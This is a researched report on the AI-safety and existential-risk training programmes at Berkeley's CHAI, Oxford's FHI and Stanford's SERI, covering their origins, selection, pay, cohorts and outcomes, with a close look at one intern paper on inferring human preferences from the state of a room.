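# Research internships and scholar programmes at Berkeley's CHAI, Oxford's FHI and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

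## What the three programmes were and where they came from

Between 2016 and 2021, three university research groups began training newcomers to do research on AI safety and other existential risks. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, took on interns and gave each a mentor. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford employed early-career researchers for two years and left them largely free to choose their own work. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) paid students to do summer projects. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of all three.

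### The field around 2016

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. In *Senior Research Scholar*, a job description for its scholar programme, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) included any outcome that would "drastically and permanently curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so a collapse that people survived but never recovered from would qualify. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI are the usual candidates. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, and AI alignment is the part of it concerned with making systems pursue what people intend.

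Very few people did AI safety research for a living in 2016. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put that year's spending at about $6.6 million, up from $1.75 million in 2014, when nearly all the work took place at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent research charity near the Berkeley campus. MIRI had the largest group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom arrived at the very end of the year, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. That makes about a dozen people at the four best-known technical groups. The count is rough because it rests partly on hearsay about hiring, and the survey left out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as software verification, without thinking of it as AI safety. Academics with small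 grants would add some more.

Posts for beginners were even scarcer. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) reported that FHI was advertising four jobs in December 2015. All were postdoctoral, so in practice applicants needed a doctorate or something close to it. A few months later, MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) offered newcomers a two-week summer course built around MIRI's own research agenda. Other openings surely existed, but these two advertisements suggest that a recent graduate who wanted to try the work could find two weeks of training or a job that required years of research experience, and not much in between.

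Newcomers also could not enrol in a degree in the subject. The usual route was to enter a doctoral programme in an established discipline and then find a supervisor who would tolerate the topic. Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, described this route in *Interested in AI Alignment? Apply to Berkeley*, an undated post from when CHAI was "just forming". Critch told applicants to first win a place at Berkeley in computer science, mathematics, logic or statistics through ordinary admissions, without Critch's help. Critch would then introduce them to a sympathetic adviser. Two years earlier, Critch wrote, nobody could have made this offer with confidence, because so few tenured academics would accept a student who wanted to work on alignment. The field also had no experts with thirty years of experience to learn from.

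Training in policy research was no better. AI Impacts suggested that somebody build a master's or doctoral course in AI strategy and policy at an existing university. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* later offered up to eight students full funding for a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, but in existing disciplines such as economics, philosophy or computer science. The students also got a desk at FHI, where the people there introduced them to the new field.

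### CHAI and the case for an academic centre

Berkeley launched CHAI in the last week of August 2016, and *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (CHAI, 2016) is dated 29 August. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and co-author of one of the most widely used textbooks on AI, leads the centre. It has its headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell (CHAI, 2022). *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) places it within the Berkeley AI Research Lab, a much broader group. CHAI works on technical AI safety, and its stated aim is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". One of its early topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value by watching what they do. The method is meant to avoid a familiar problem with written instructions: a robot told only to clean the bath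 might wipe it with somebody's white dress, because nobody had mentioned that the dress was worth more than a clean bath.

Open Philanthropy made the founding grant and published its reasons in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. It wanted to establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the topic and work on it. It expected that curious researchers would find people at the centre to talk to, and that some would build careers in the subject. It also expected that researchers already committed to AI safety could spend more time on it. Finally, it thought a well-funded centre at a major university would help make the work a normal part of machine learning, which would be harder for a charity outside the universities.

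As evidence for this, Open Philanthropy cited its own unfinished study of how fields get built, which had given it the impression that new academic centres were a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because centres may be just as common in the efforts that failed. The foundation was also betting on Russell himself, as it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about.

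Open Philanthropy attached a forecast to the grant, which is unusual for a funder. It gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers. Spending and reputation are fair signs of a healthy institution, but they do not measure how many newcomers took up AI safety because the centre existed, which was the first benefit the foundation listed.

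### FHI and the case for a scholar programme

FHI was much older. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and led it until it closed in April 2024. The technology entrepreneur James Martin funded its first three years. For its first few years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) traces the turn to AI to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, added a programme on AI governance in 2017, and had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. It also worked on biological risks and on what its members called macrostrategy, research on which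 present actions matter most for the long-term future.

By then FHI drew plenty of applicants whenever it advertised a job, but Sandberg, who worked there almost from the start, recalls a frequent feeling that they "were too focused on narrow topics" and did not much care to connect their research with anyone else's. In response, FHI launched the Research Scholars Programme (RSP) in 2018 under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. Promising young researchers would spend two years at the institute and learn its broad approach by working there.

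Sandberg was writing six years after the fact and warns that the history is neither unbiased nor complete, but it fits well with what FHI told applicants at the time. In its *Research Scholars Programme*, FHI sought people who had many ideas and had not yet chosen among them. It advised that those who already knew what they wanted to work on in the long term might do better to start at once and work with experts in that area, for instance by taking a PhD.

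The two older groups were trying to solve different problems. Open Philanthropy expected a centre at Berkeley to bring more people into a tiny field. FHI already had plenty of interested people and hoped to turn some of them into a kind of researcher that ordinary academic training seldom produced. The number of participants who stayed in AI safety is directly relevant to the first aim but only loosely relevant to the second, especially since FHI was happy for its scholars to go into grant-making or policy.

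### SERI

SERI, which Stanford launched on 15 May 2020, was the youngest of the three programmes and aimed at the least experienced people. Its leaders were Stephen Luby, a professor in the School of Medicine, and Paul Edwards, director of the university's programme in Science, Technology and Society. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), it set out to engage students and professors in work on risks that could destroy civilisation or end the species. AI was one of several such risks. The first applicants for its summer projects proposed work on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most often, climate change. Luby said that students had shown an interest in catastrophic risks and that the organisers wanted to help them build the skills to take the subject seriously.

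### A short timeline

- **2016:** CHAI opens at Berkeley in August.
- **2017:** In February MIRI (2017) announces a summer research internship that it will run jointly with CHAI.
- **2018:** FHI launches the RSP and its DPhil scholarships. The first scholarships are for students who start their degrees in the 2019–2020 academic year.
- **2020:** SERI opens in May and funds its first undergraduate projects that summer. FHI's scholars help to run a new Summer Research Fellowship. The Future of Humanity Institute advertises about eight salaried places for a second cohort of scholars, likely to start in spring 2021. Late in the year Oxford freezes FHI's hiring, new research scholars included, as the journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.
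- **2021:** SERI runs its summer fellowship again, and the website that hosts the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* still lists projects from both years. FHI does not reopen its own summer fellowship to applicants.

### Internships, scholar programmes, fellowships and workshops

The organisers used these labels loosely, and FHI described the RSP as "somewhere between a research degree, a residency, and a research fellowship". But the formats differ in length, pay and purpose, so it is fair to expect different things of each.

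An internship is a placement of a few months in a research group. In their 2017 call, CHAI and MIRI assumed most interns would stay for twelve weeks from early June, and promised to cover basic living expenses. The purpose was to complete one piece of research with help. CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) describes interns who each pursued their own project, mentored by a PhD student, and got a sense of what a doctorate would be like.

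FHI's scholar programme employed senior research scholars on full-time contracts of 24 months, and one early advertisement listed a salary of £32,236 to £36,609 a year. Scholars had to do some research, but the contracts were long to give them time to work out what was worth doing.

Summer fellowships are short, like internships, but organisers build them around a single project and need not place the fellow in an established team. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) asked each fellow in its six-week Summer Research Fellowship to lead a project, with one of the research scholars as mentor, and to finish with a research article or something similar. SERI planned to pay undergraduates a $7,500 stipend for a summer project, and applicants had to find a mentor before applying.

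A workshop teaches or gathers a group of people for a few days to a few weeks, as MIRI's two-week course did in 2016. Participants do not take up a post, so they receive no salary, even if the organisers cover their costs. An independent workshop is run by a charity or a group of volunteers without a university host.

### Two meanings of "staying"

Whether a programme retained its participants depends on where they were meant to stay. Field retention is the share of participants who still work on AI safety or other existential risks at a stated later date, and institutional retention is the share still at the host institute, or in academia, at that date.

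Beth Barnes's career shows how much field retention and institutional retention can differ. Barnes was one of CHAI's interns in the 2017 and 2018 cohorts and left for a position at DeepMind. METR's *Beth Barnes* records that Barnes then worked at OpenAI on ways to supervise AI systems and to check models for misalignment before release, and went on to found METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Barnes is a clear success for the internship on field retention but a loss on institutional retention, since METR is neither part of Berkeley nor a university. Conversely, a former intern who completed a doctorate at Berkeley on an unrelated problem would count towards institutional retention but not field retention.

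The date of a survey matters too. According to METR, Barnes worked at DeepMind on scaling laws for forecasting progress in deep learning. Some people would call that AI safety research and others would not, so a survey taken in those years could have counted Barnes as a safety researcher or not.

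## How the Berkeley internship worked

In February 2017 CHAI and MIRI jointly called for summer interns and warned that the programme was new and "somewhat experimental". At CHAI, Daniel Filan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell would supervise work on inferring people's preferences, on keeping machines open to correction, and on games in which a robot tries to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. At MIRI, Jessica Taylor, Scott Garrabrant and Patrick LaVictoire offered the open problems in MIRI's two research agendas, which focused more on the theory of how an ideal agent should reason. Andrew Critch, who belonged to both groups, offered topics including the game theory of programs that can read each other's source code.

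Applicants sent a CV, a piece of technical writing of which they were the main author, and a one- or two-page proposal aimed at a particular adviser or agenda. The proposal was not binding; the organisers wanted to see whether an applicant could suggest a concrete approach to a problem. They said plainly that supervisors would guide the research but interns had to know the material already. They expected most successful applicants to have or be working towards a PhD, or to be exceptional undergraduate or master's students with publications or projects. The first internship therefore did little for ordinary recent graduates who wanted to try the work.

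By January 2018 CHAI was advertising under its own name. Filan posted *Research internship position at CHAI* (DanielFilan, 2018) on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, and a moderator moved it off the front page under a rule against organisational announcements. Nearly two years later CHAI's assistant director posted *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15* (martinfukui, 2019) on the same forum, saying that the centre relied partly on word of mouth and asking readers to pass the application on. Recruiting like this mostly reaches people who already care about AI safety, some of whom would probably have stayed in the field without an internship.

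### From application to offer

The formal requirements changed little over the years. CHAI (2020) asked for a background in mathematics and computer science, and considered research experience in machine learning a strong advantage but did not require it. Undergraduates, doctoral students and working software engineers could apply if they wanted to move into CHAI's kind of research.

CHAI described its selection process most fully in late 2023, when it was recruiting for 2024. Applicants sent a CV, an academic transcript and either a research proposal or a cover letter. People with a project in mind wrote a proposal, as everyone had to in 2017, and described the mentoring they would like. Everyone else wrote a cover letter explaining why they had chosen CHAI, what they hoped to gain and which parts of AI interested them. Most interns had no project of their own when they arrived, so the cover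 letter was the more common choice, and CHAI used the interviews to match each person to a mentor who already had a suitable idea.

Staff first screened applications for motivation, research potential, grades, experience and programming ability. Successful applicants took an online programming test, and those who passed met the mentors in January. Individual mentors made the decisions from then on. They interviewed applicants whose applications they liked, and an applicant with several offers could choose between them. Offers went out in February for a start around April or May, about half a year after the application. An able applicant could presumably pass the test and still not get an offer if no mentor had a suitable project that year.

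Interns in that round earned $5,000 a month at Berkeley or $3,500 a month if they worked remotely. Over the usual 12 to 16 weeks, the Berkeley rate comes to roughly $14,000 to $18,000. CHAI had promised its 2017 interns only basic living expenses. Its announcements do not include the number of applicants for any year, so an acceptance rate can't be calculated from them.

### Mentors and cohorts

CHAI's early cohorts were small. It named nine interns from 2017 and 2018 combined, and its members mentored eight interns remotely in summer 2020, during the pandemic. CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) lists who worked with whom. Three of the eight were undergraduates, three were current or incoming master's students, one was a doctoral student, and one, Harry Giles, was a mathematics graduate who had worked in finance for a few years.

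Most of the mentors were PhD students, and the projects tended to be close to their own research. Sergei Volodin, a master's student in Lausanne, worked with Adam Gleave on defences against adversarial policies. Gleave had just published a paper demonstrating these policies, which beat an opposing AI player by behaving in a strange, seemingly random way. Stephen Casper, a Harvard undergraduate, worked with Filan on whether neural networks divide into modules that a person could interpret separately.

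The following year CHAI (2021) welcomed sixteen people, again remotely, and called them its largest cohort. Thirteen were interns and three were "collaborators", two of whom worked alongside Gleave. CHAI's *Our People* lists all three collaborators as former interns, so the difference was apparently slight. The number of 2021 alumni is thirteen or sixteen, depending on whether the collaborators are counted.

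By 2025 the programme had grown again. A month into an internship, Rachum (2025) mentioned 20 other interns in *Research update*, a letter to friends and followers.

### Seminars, the workshop and the office

Besides working on a project, interns took part in the life of the centre. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, listed four kinds of formal training open to every student at CHAI, interns included:

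- advice from faculty and graduate students
- two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary
- graduate courses, which students could take or help to teach
- the selection and mentoring of interns

The last two were of little use to a summer intern, because the three courses Russell named all ran in spring or autumn and a newcomer on a twelve-week placement was unlikely to select the next cohort. In practice, an intern got the advice and the seminars, where outside speakers included researchers from OpenAI, FHI and several universities.

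Interns could also attend CHAI's annual workshop, which was otherwise hard for beginners to get into because the organisers chose participants recommended by past attendees. It grew from 30 people in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when it was held online. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) records more than 200 people at the June 2023 workshop, at a conference centre on the Californian coast. They heard a tutorial in each of eight subjects, from the alignment of language models to AI governance, before splitting into smaller sessions. A little over half of the 2020 participants told CHAI that the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. That figure includes established professors, and CHAI did not separate out the interns.

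CHAI's graduate students thought the centre's informal side mattered more to their training than any of this. They valued mentoring one another, arguing, and sharing a building with the much larger Berkeley AI Research Lab. If they were right, the remote cohorts of 2020 and 2021 missed much of the benefit of being at a university.

Rachum's letter describes some of what those cohorts missed. CHAI occupied three rows of desks on the lab's floor, just outside the campus. Every intern had a research direction, though many had teamed up. Rachum had worked alone for the previous three years and preferred to keep making every research decision without a partner, but enjoyed being in an office full of people. Rachum also gave a talk at the weekly all-hands meeting about why cooperation among simulated agents rises and falls.

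### One project in detail

One of the early internships led to a 2019 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Its authors include Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Jordan Alexander, both from CHAI's first two cohorts. The PhD student Rohin Shah mentored them.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) deals with the problem that people tell a robot the goal and forget to mention what it should leave alone. Inverse reinforcement learning can fill in some of these gaps, but the robot needs to watch a person act. The researchers asked whether a robot could learn something about people's preferences before seeing anyone act, just from the state of the room when it was switched on.

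In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. Suppose she would have broken it in half of her possible histories if she did not care about vases, and in almost none if she did. An unbroken vase is then about twice as likely if she cares, so the robot should lean towards going round it. The robot learns much less from the carpet, which would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on it.

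To turn this into an algorithm, the researchers described each situation *s* by a list of features, *f(s)*, such as the number of broken vases. Alice's preferences are a list of weights, θ, one for each feature, and the value she places on a situation is the weighted sum θ·*f(s)*. They modelled her as roughly rational, meaning she nearly always takes an action that is clearly better than the others, and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good.

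In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the machine sees a whole sequence of actions and looks for the weights that make the sequence most likely. Here it sees only the final situation, *s*₀. The algorithm therefore adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

p(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over every history of *T* steps that ends in *s*₀

The algorithm then looks for the weights that maximise this sum, starting from a guess and improving it in small steps. For each possible history, it calculates how the weights would have to change to make that history more likely. It averages these changes, giving the most influence to the histories that are most probable given the observed room and the current guess. Shah and colleagues called the method Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). Finally, the robot adds the inferred weights to the ones in its instructions,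 with a setting that controls how much the instructions count.

They tested RLSP in small grid worlds against three simpler robots. One only followed its instructions. Another also avoided changing the features it had first observed. The third used relative reachability, a 2018 method that penalises actions that make some situations permanently unreachable.

| Test | Instructions only | Avoid any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
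|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train included in the instructions | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

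The toy train test shows a problem with only avoiding change. The train moved around its track by itself, so the cautious robot immediately broke it to keep it in the same place. In the apple test, the robot had no instructions. It found two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice started. Using RLSP, it inferred that she wanted apples picked and continued picking them. Methods that only penalise change cannot discover a task this way.

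In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that the train should keep running, and it put in the other battery. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting to get rid of them would have left almost the same evidence as wanting a working train.

The last test was designed to expose a weakness. Alice's sensible routes never went near the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked straight through it. Oddly, the robot avoided breaking the vase when it was not told where Alice had started, because it then had to consider routes on which she would have met the vase.

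The results also depended on how long the robot assumed Alice had been acting. If it assumed 100 steps, it inferred from two apples that she hardly cared about apples. Its inferences about what to leave alone stayed more reliable, since the longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that somebody is protecting it.

Unlike a real house, the test worlds all had hand-picked features, fully known rules and few enough situations for a computer to list them all. The researchers also pointed out a gap in the basic idea. The method would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people did not put it there. The paper neatly demonstrates that a room contains evidence about its owner's wishes, but the method is a long way from something a household robot could use. Russell, the head of the centre that produced the paper, made the generous forecast in his 2020 report that Shah's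 research, and this paper in particular, would probably come to be seen as foundational.

The interns' share of the work is only partly documented. Shah and Krasheninnikov contributed equally, according to a footnote in the paper. According to another, Krasheninnikov, then at the University of Amsterdam, and Alexander, from Stanford, did their work at Berkeley. Krasheninnikov also had a separate CHAI project with Critch on the mathematical properties of the kind of inverse reinforcement learning that RLSP extends. The paper's appendix contains a derivation of an exact version of a formula that earlier researchers had only approximated. This would fit that project well, but there is no record of who derived it, or of what Alexander did. Shah was fairly new to the subject too, having switched from the theory of programming languages and joined CHAI in autumn 2017.

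The project was unusual for an internship. It led to a paper at a leading conference, and CHAI notes that Krasheninnikov worked at the centre three times. A later intern, David Lindner of ETH Zurich, joined Shah on the obvious next step, trying to infer preferences from the state of more complex environments. Keeping the same mentor let a long piece of research continue across several short placements.

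### What mentors gained and what limited the programme

According to Russell's 2020 report, mentors consistently found that supervising interns improved their management skills and helped their own research. The report is the centre's own account of its achievements and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. A doctoral student who supervises an intern gets practice at running a project and several months of skilled help on a question they already care about. Rachel Freedman, a PhD student, and Oliver Daniels-Koch, an intern, wrote a paper on how an AI system should learn from several people with different areas of expertise. It won an award at a machine learning safety workshop in 2022.

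Mentors were also the main constraint on the number of interns. Each intern needed a mentor with a suitable project and time to supervise it for a few months, and most potential mentors had a thesis to write. In summer 2020, Gleave and Michael Dennis, another PhD student, were already mentoring two interns each. CHAI planned only a modest increase in the number of interns that year. Some former interns later eased the shortage by returning as mentors, including Erik Jenner, from the 2021 cohort, and Julian Yocum.

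Placements lasted twelve to sixteen weeks, which is enough time for a small result but less than most people need to learn a new field, find a good question and answer it. Looking back on its first two cohorts, CHAI described mentors seeing interns "all the way to publication". By November 2020 it said only that a project "may culminate" in a workshop or conference paper. A workshop paper is a more realistic target, because workshops usually accept shorter and less finished work than the main conference they accompany. CHAI's news includes a recent example, a paper by the intern Tianyi Qiu that applies the theory of collective choice to AI alignment. A workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted it in 2024.

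Because CHAI preferred experienced applicants, some interns were already working on AI safety when they arrived. Neel Nanda, in the 2021 cohort, had spent the previous year on projects at FHI and DeepMind. Alex Turner, one of the early interns, was a doctoral student who had already proposed a method for limiting an AI system's side effects. If interns like these stayed in the field, it would be hard to give CHAI much of the credit, since their careers had begun elsewhere.

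A few months at the centre could still change what an experienced person worked on. Matthew Rahtz, an intern in 2018, reported leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". CHAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it isn't evidence of how often this happened.

### The internship since 2024

In April 2024 CHAI added an internship in AI policy for students of subjects such as political science and public policy as well as computer science. CHAI (2024) wanted interns who could turn policy goals into technical requirements and technical concerns into policy. The pay and length were the same as for the technical internship, but the work was in person only, and CHAI did not list a programming test. It expected each intern to publish a paper as first author. The application deadline was fifteen days after the announcement.

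The technical internship has changed little. For the 2026 round, which closed on 5 October 2025, *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* lists the same length and monthly pay as in late 2023, and says CHAI still prefers people to come to Berkeley. It also says that most projects lead to first-author workshop papers, but this may not be reliable because the notice is an AI-generated summary on a job board and gives no numbers.

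The research has become broader. CHAI's undated list of internship mentors gives their number as seven but describes ten. Several work on problems that the 2017 advisers would have recognised. Ben Plaut, for example, wants to train AI systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or hold back. He gives the example of a robot that has never seen a vase and does not know whether breaking one is bad. Mark Bedaywi studies how to build machines that are mathematically guaranteed to cooperate with people. But Sidhika Balachandar works on fairness and healthcare, especially how to build models when data on outcomes are missing or biased, and Jonathan Stray studies how search engines, chatbots and social media choose what to show people.

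An intern could do excellent work with Balachandar on topics unrelated to existential risk. Measuring how many recent interns stayed in the field therefore requires knowing who mentored each intern, as well as where they went next.

It is unclear whether CHAI will run a 2027 internship. Its deadlines in recent years have fallen between early October and mid-December. No call for 2027 had circulated widely by early December 2026, though CHAI may have posted one on its jobs page.

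## How Oxford's Research Scholars Programme worked

FHI's research scholars had to find their own ideas, whereas most CHAI interns worked on an idea their mentor already had. FHI paid its scholars for two years to get better at telling good ideas from bad ones. Besides research, it encouraged them to advise governments, write software, run summer schools or set up organisations, as long as they had thought about the long-term consequences first.

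Owen Cotton-Barratt, the programme's director, started it without a written theory of how it would do good. In *AMA* (Cotton-Barratt, 2020), an "ask me anything" session on an online forum, Cotton-Barratt described being fairly sure that something like it would be valuable and wanting to find out what worked by trying it. The field needed more people who could choose well among countless options. Cotton-Barratt thought that other jobs besides research called for this ability, such as choosing which projects to fund.

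### Two cohorts, and a third that never started

FHI took on nine scholars in October 2018 and ten more after a second call in early 2019. The second call's job description for senior scholars has no year on it, but it gives "Friday 22nd February" as the date for contacting longlisted applicants, which matches the 2019 calendar.

The call for applications announced in August 2020 was for a third cohort, as Rose Hadshar, the programme's project manager, wrote in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (rosehadshar, 2020). The Future of Humanity Institute's announcement that month called it the second. Hadshar counted 19 scholars by then, which matches the nine and ten who started in the first two rounds. The institute may have counted those rounds as one, or its announcement may contain a mistake.

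FHI planned to interview candidates for the third cohort in early October 2020, but nobody from that round started because of Oxford's hiring freeze. FHI then told people to expect a new call for applications in 2021, but never took on another cohort.

The 19 scholars left in stages. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* reports ten people leaving in autumn 2020, one more than had started in October 2018, so someone from the second cohort had probably left early, which FHI allowed. The others' two-year contracts would have run out during 2021, and the last scholars probably left then, although FHI could extend contracts and there is no record of a final date. Carla Zoe Cremer was one of the later leavers. CERN's speaker biography, *Cremer, Carla Zoe*, describes Cremer as a research scholar who would start an Oxford doctorate in autumn 2021.

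### Choosing the scholars

FHI recruited scholars at two levels. Research scholars typically had, or were about to finish, a first degree in a technical subject such as mathematics, biology or economics. Senior research scholars had a doctorate, or a master's degree and some further research experience. Scholars at both levels did much the same work, and applicants who were unsure which to choose could apply for both.

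The programme's entry requirements were much looser than those for FHI's ordinary jobs, such as the postdoctoral posts it advertised in 2015. By 2020 FHI was telling would-be scholars that the programme had no specific degree requirement, that historians and philosophers might fit in well, and that nobody needed first-class marks. The institute's *Open Positions at FHI* describes the programme as suitable for people without a doctorate and for postdoctoral researchers who wanted to change fields.

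Applicants sent a CV, a covering letter, the names of two referees and a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words. In 2020 the statement had three parts:

- about 250 words listing concrete questions that the applicant was curious about and could imagine answering within months or years
- about 250 words listing projects that might be valuable for the world
- two descriptions, of about 350 words each, of projects that the applicant could carry out

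For each of the two projects, applicants explained why it would be valuable, how they would go about it and what worried them most about it. FHI preferred the two projects to be rather different. It did not expect polished ideas, and successful applicants were free to drop them. In its 2019 call for senior scholars, FHI had asked only for three project ideas, so it added these questions later, at least at that level.

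One applicant later published their September 2020 statement as *Retrospective On My 2020 FHI Research Scholar Application*. The first question it listed was how much AI systems might speed up work such as chip design and programming. Looking back, the applicant still found the question interesting but considered it a detail in a larger argument about how soon AI would start to improve itself. FHI wanted scholars to get better at making this distinction between important and merely interesting questions.

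FHI took up references for the people on its longlist and set them a trial task, which in 2019 was a short piece of analysis that took two to four hours. It then interviewed a shortlist, in Oxford or remotely. Hadshar told one enquirer that some otherwise qualified people had missed out on a place because they described the value of their ideas too narrowly and left out the long term, and others because they sounded too confident and ignored what might go wrong.

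CHAI, by contrast, tested whether applicants could program and then looked for a mentor with a suitable project. FHI did not need to find a matching project for each scholar, so it could choose people for their curiosity and judgement, although these are harder to test than programming.

### How hard it was to get in

Hadshar gave approximate application figures for both cohorts and for FHI's Summer Research Fellowship. Max Daniel, a scholar from the first cohort, added a figure for the previous year's summer fellowship, which the Centre for Effective Altruism had run. Many people at FHI belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

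| Programme | Applicants | Starters | Share who started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scholars, first cohort (2018) | about 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Research scholars, second cohort (2019) | about 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Centre for Effective Altruism summer fellowship (2019) | about 90 | 11 | 12% |
| FHI summer fellowship (2020) | about 300 | 27 | 9% |

The summer fellowship was extremely competitive, but its applicants were still about twice as likely to get in as applicants to the second cohort of scholars. The difference isn't surprising, since summer fellows stayed for six weeks and scholars received a salary for two years.

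The percentages for the scholars slightly understate an applicant's chance of an offer, because a few people turned their offers down. If three people had declined in the second round, for example, FHI would have made 13 offers, an offer rate of 5%.

Cotton-Barratt also recalled, without checking, that just under half of the entrants had been strangers to everyone on the selection committee when they applied, and that about half of the rest had spoken to Cotton-Barratt once. That leaves roughly a quarter, or about five of the 19, whom the selectors knew better.

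Daniel was one of those five or so, having spoken to Cotton-Barratt several times since 2017. But Daniel did not know any of the other eight people in the first cohort even moderately well. Daniel had briefly met two of them at events and recognised the names of two others, and the remaining four were strangers. This surprised Daniel, who had worked for an effective altruism organisation since 2016 and thought the movement too insular.

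FHI evidently accepted some people its selectors had never met, though they were not necessarily new to the field. One scholar had led the research team at an effective altruism organisation before joining. Cotton-Barratt thought that several scholars benefited from having spent part of their careers elsewhere first. These scholars might well have gone on to work on existential risk without FHI, so their later careers are weak evidence of what the programme achieved.

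### The two years

Scholars decided how to spend most of their time. They divided it between research, learning, practical projects and what FHI called "meta", which meant planning their work and reflecting on how it was going. They didn't have to specialise. Some studied a few related questions in depth, and others moved between fields.

The formal structure was light and partly optional. Four times a year, scholars could join a project cycle, in which they spent six weeks on a small research project of their choice under a supervisor. A scholar who joined every cycle would spend 24 weeks of the year on these projects, leaving more than half the year for other things. In the second year, scholars did a major project of three to six months, which was supposed to produce something useful that other people could see.

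Each scholar also met a personal adviser once a fortnight to discuss plans and difficulties. Every three months, scholars reviewed the past quarter's work with an advisory board whose members they had chosen themselves. This let a biologist, say, find people who understood biology, but it also let scholars avoid their harshest critics. The programme held weekly check-ins, a fortnightly seminar on work in progress and occasional retreats. FHI thought that scholars needed less of this support over time and was happy for them to spend long periods with collaborators elsewhere, and some visited CHAI.

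FHI expected scholars to benefit more from being at FHI than from the programme's formal structure. Scholars had to live in the UK and normally spent about three days a week in the office, where they could have lunch with people from FHI and several neighbouring organisations. As at CHAI, scholars lost much of this during the pandemic. The first cohort had about a year and a half of ordinary office life before FHI's staff began working from home in early 2020. The second cohort spent more than half of its time at FHI under pandemic conditions.

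The two-year contract suited FHI as well as the scholars. According to Sandberg, it was almost impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so FHI used contracts of two or three years to take chances on people who might not work out. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of those it hired. That figure covers the whole institute, but it suggests that, by design, most scholars would have had to leave after two years even without the hiring freeze.

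### What scholars liked

In August 2020 Hadshar published answers from about 11 of the 19 scholars to questions about the programme. These are the best surviving evidence of what it was like, but they come from a friendly source, since Hadshar managed the programme and was recruiting for the next round. Hadshar left out some questions because few people had answered them or the answers seemed unhelpful, and lightly edited the remaining answers. Hadshar also warned that the sample was probably not representative.

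Scholars most often praised the freedom. Several had joined because they wanted time to figure out what to work on. One said the programme had provided the money, institutional support and company needed to get established in a new field, and called it "the best career decision I could have made at the time". Others valued the conversations at FHI, which gave them ideas for new projects and for improving the ones they had.

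Only one of the published answers mentions university affiliation directly, listing it with funding and flexibility. David Manheim, an outside researcher who worked with several scholars, thought affiliation would matter more later. He predicted that in five years former scholars would find FHI a prestigious line on their CVs, especially if they applied for policy or academic jobs outside effective altruism. That seems likely enough, but it was a forecast rather than an account of scholars' experience.

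Most of what the scholars praised did not obviously depend on Oxford. A charity with enough money could also have given them two free years and interesting colleagues. It might have struggled to attract the same colleagues, though, because some were at FHI partly for their academic careers.

Some scholars benefited in ways FHI did not particularly advertise. One reported that the programme had helped much more with personal growth and "soft skills" than with their career or with doing good. Another valued having time to improve their physical and mental health.

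### What they found hard

This freedom was also the most common difficulty. One scholar had expected to cope well because they had written a master's thesis in mathematics with hardly any supervision, but later realised how much the discipline had helped. The thesis supervisor had suggested which theorem to prove, a proof was either valid or not, and the scholar had years of experience and a group of fellow mathematicians to help judge what was worth trying. At FHI the scholar could use any method from any discipline, but usually lacked the experience to tell whether a paper was any good or whether the work was going too slowly.

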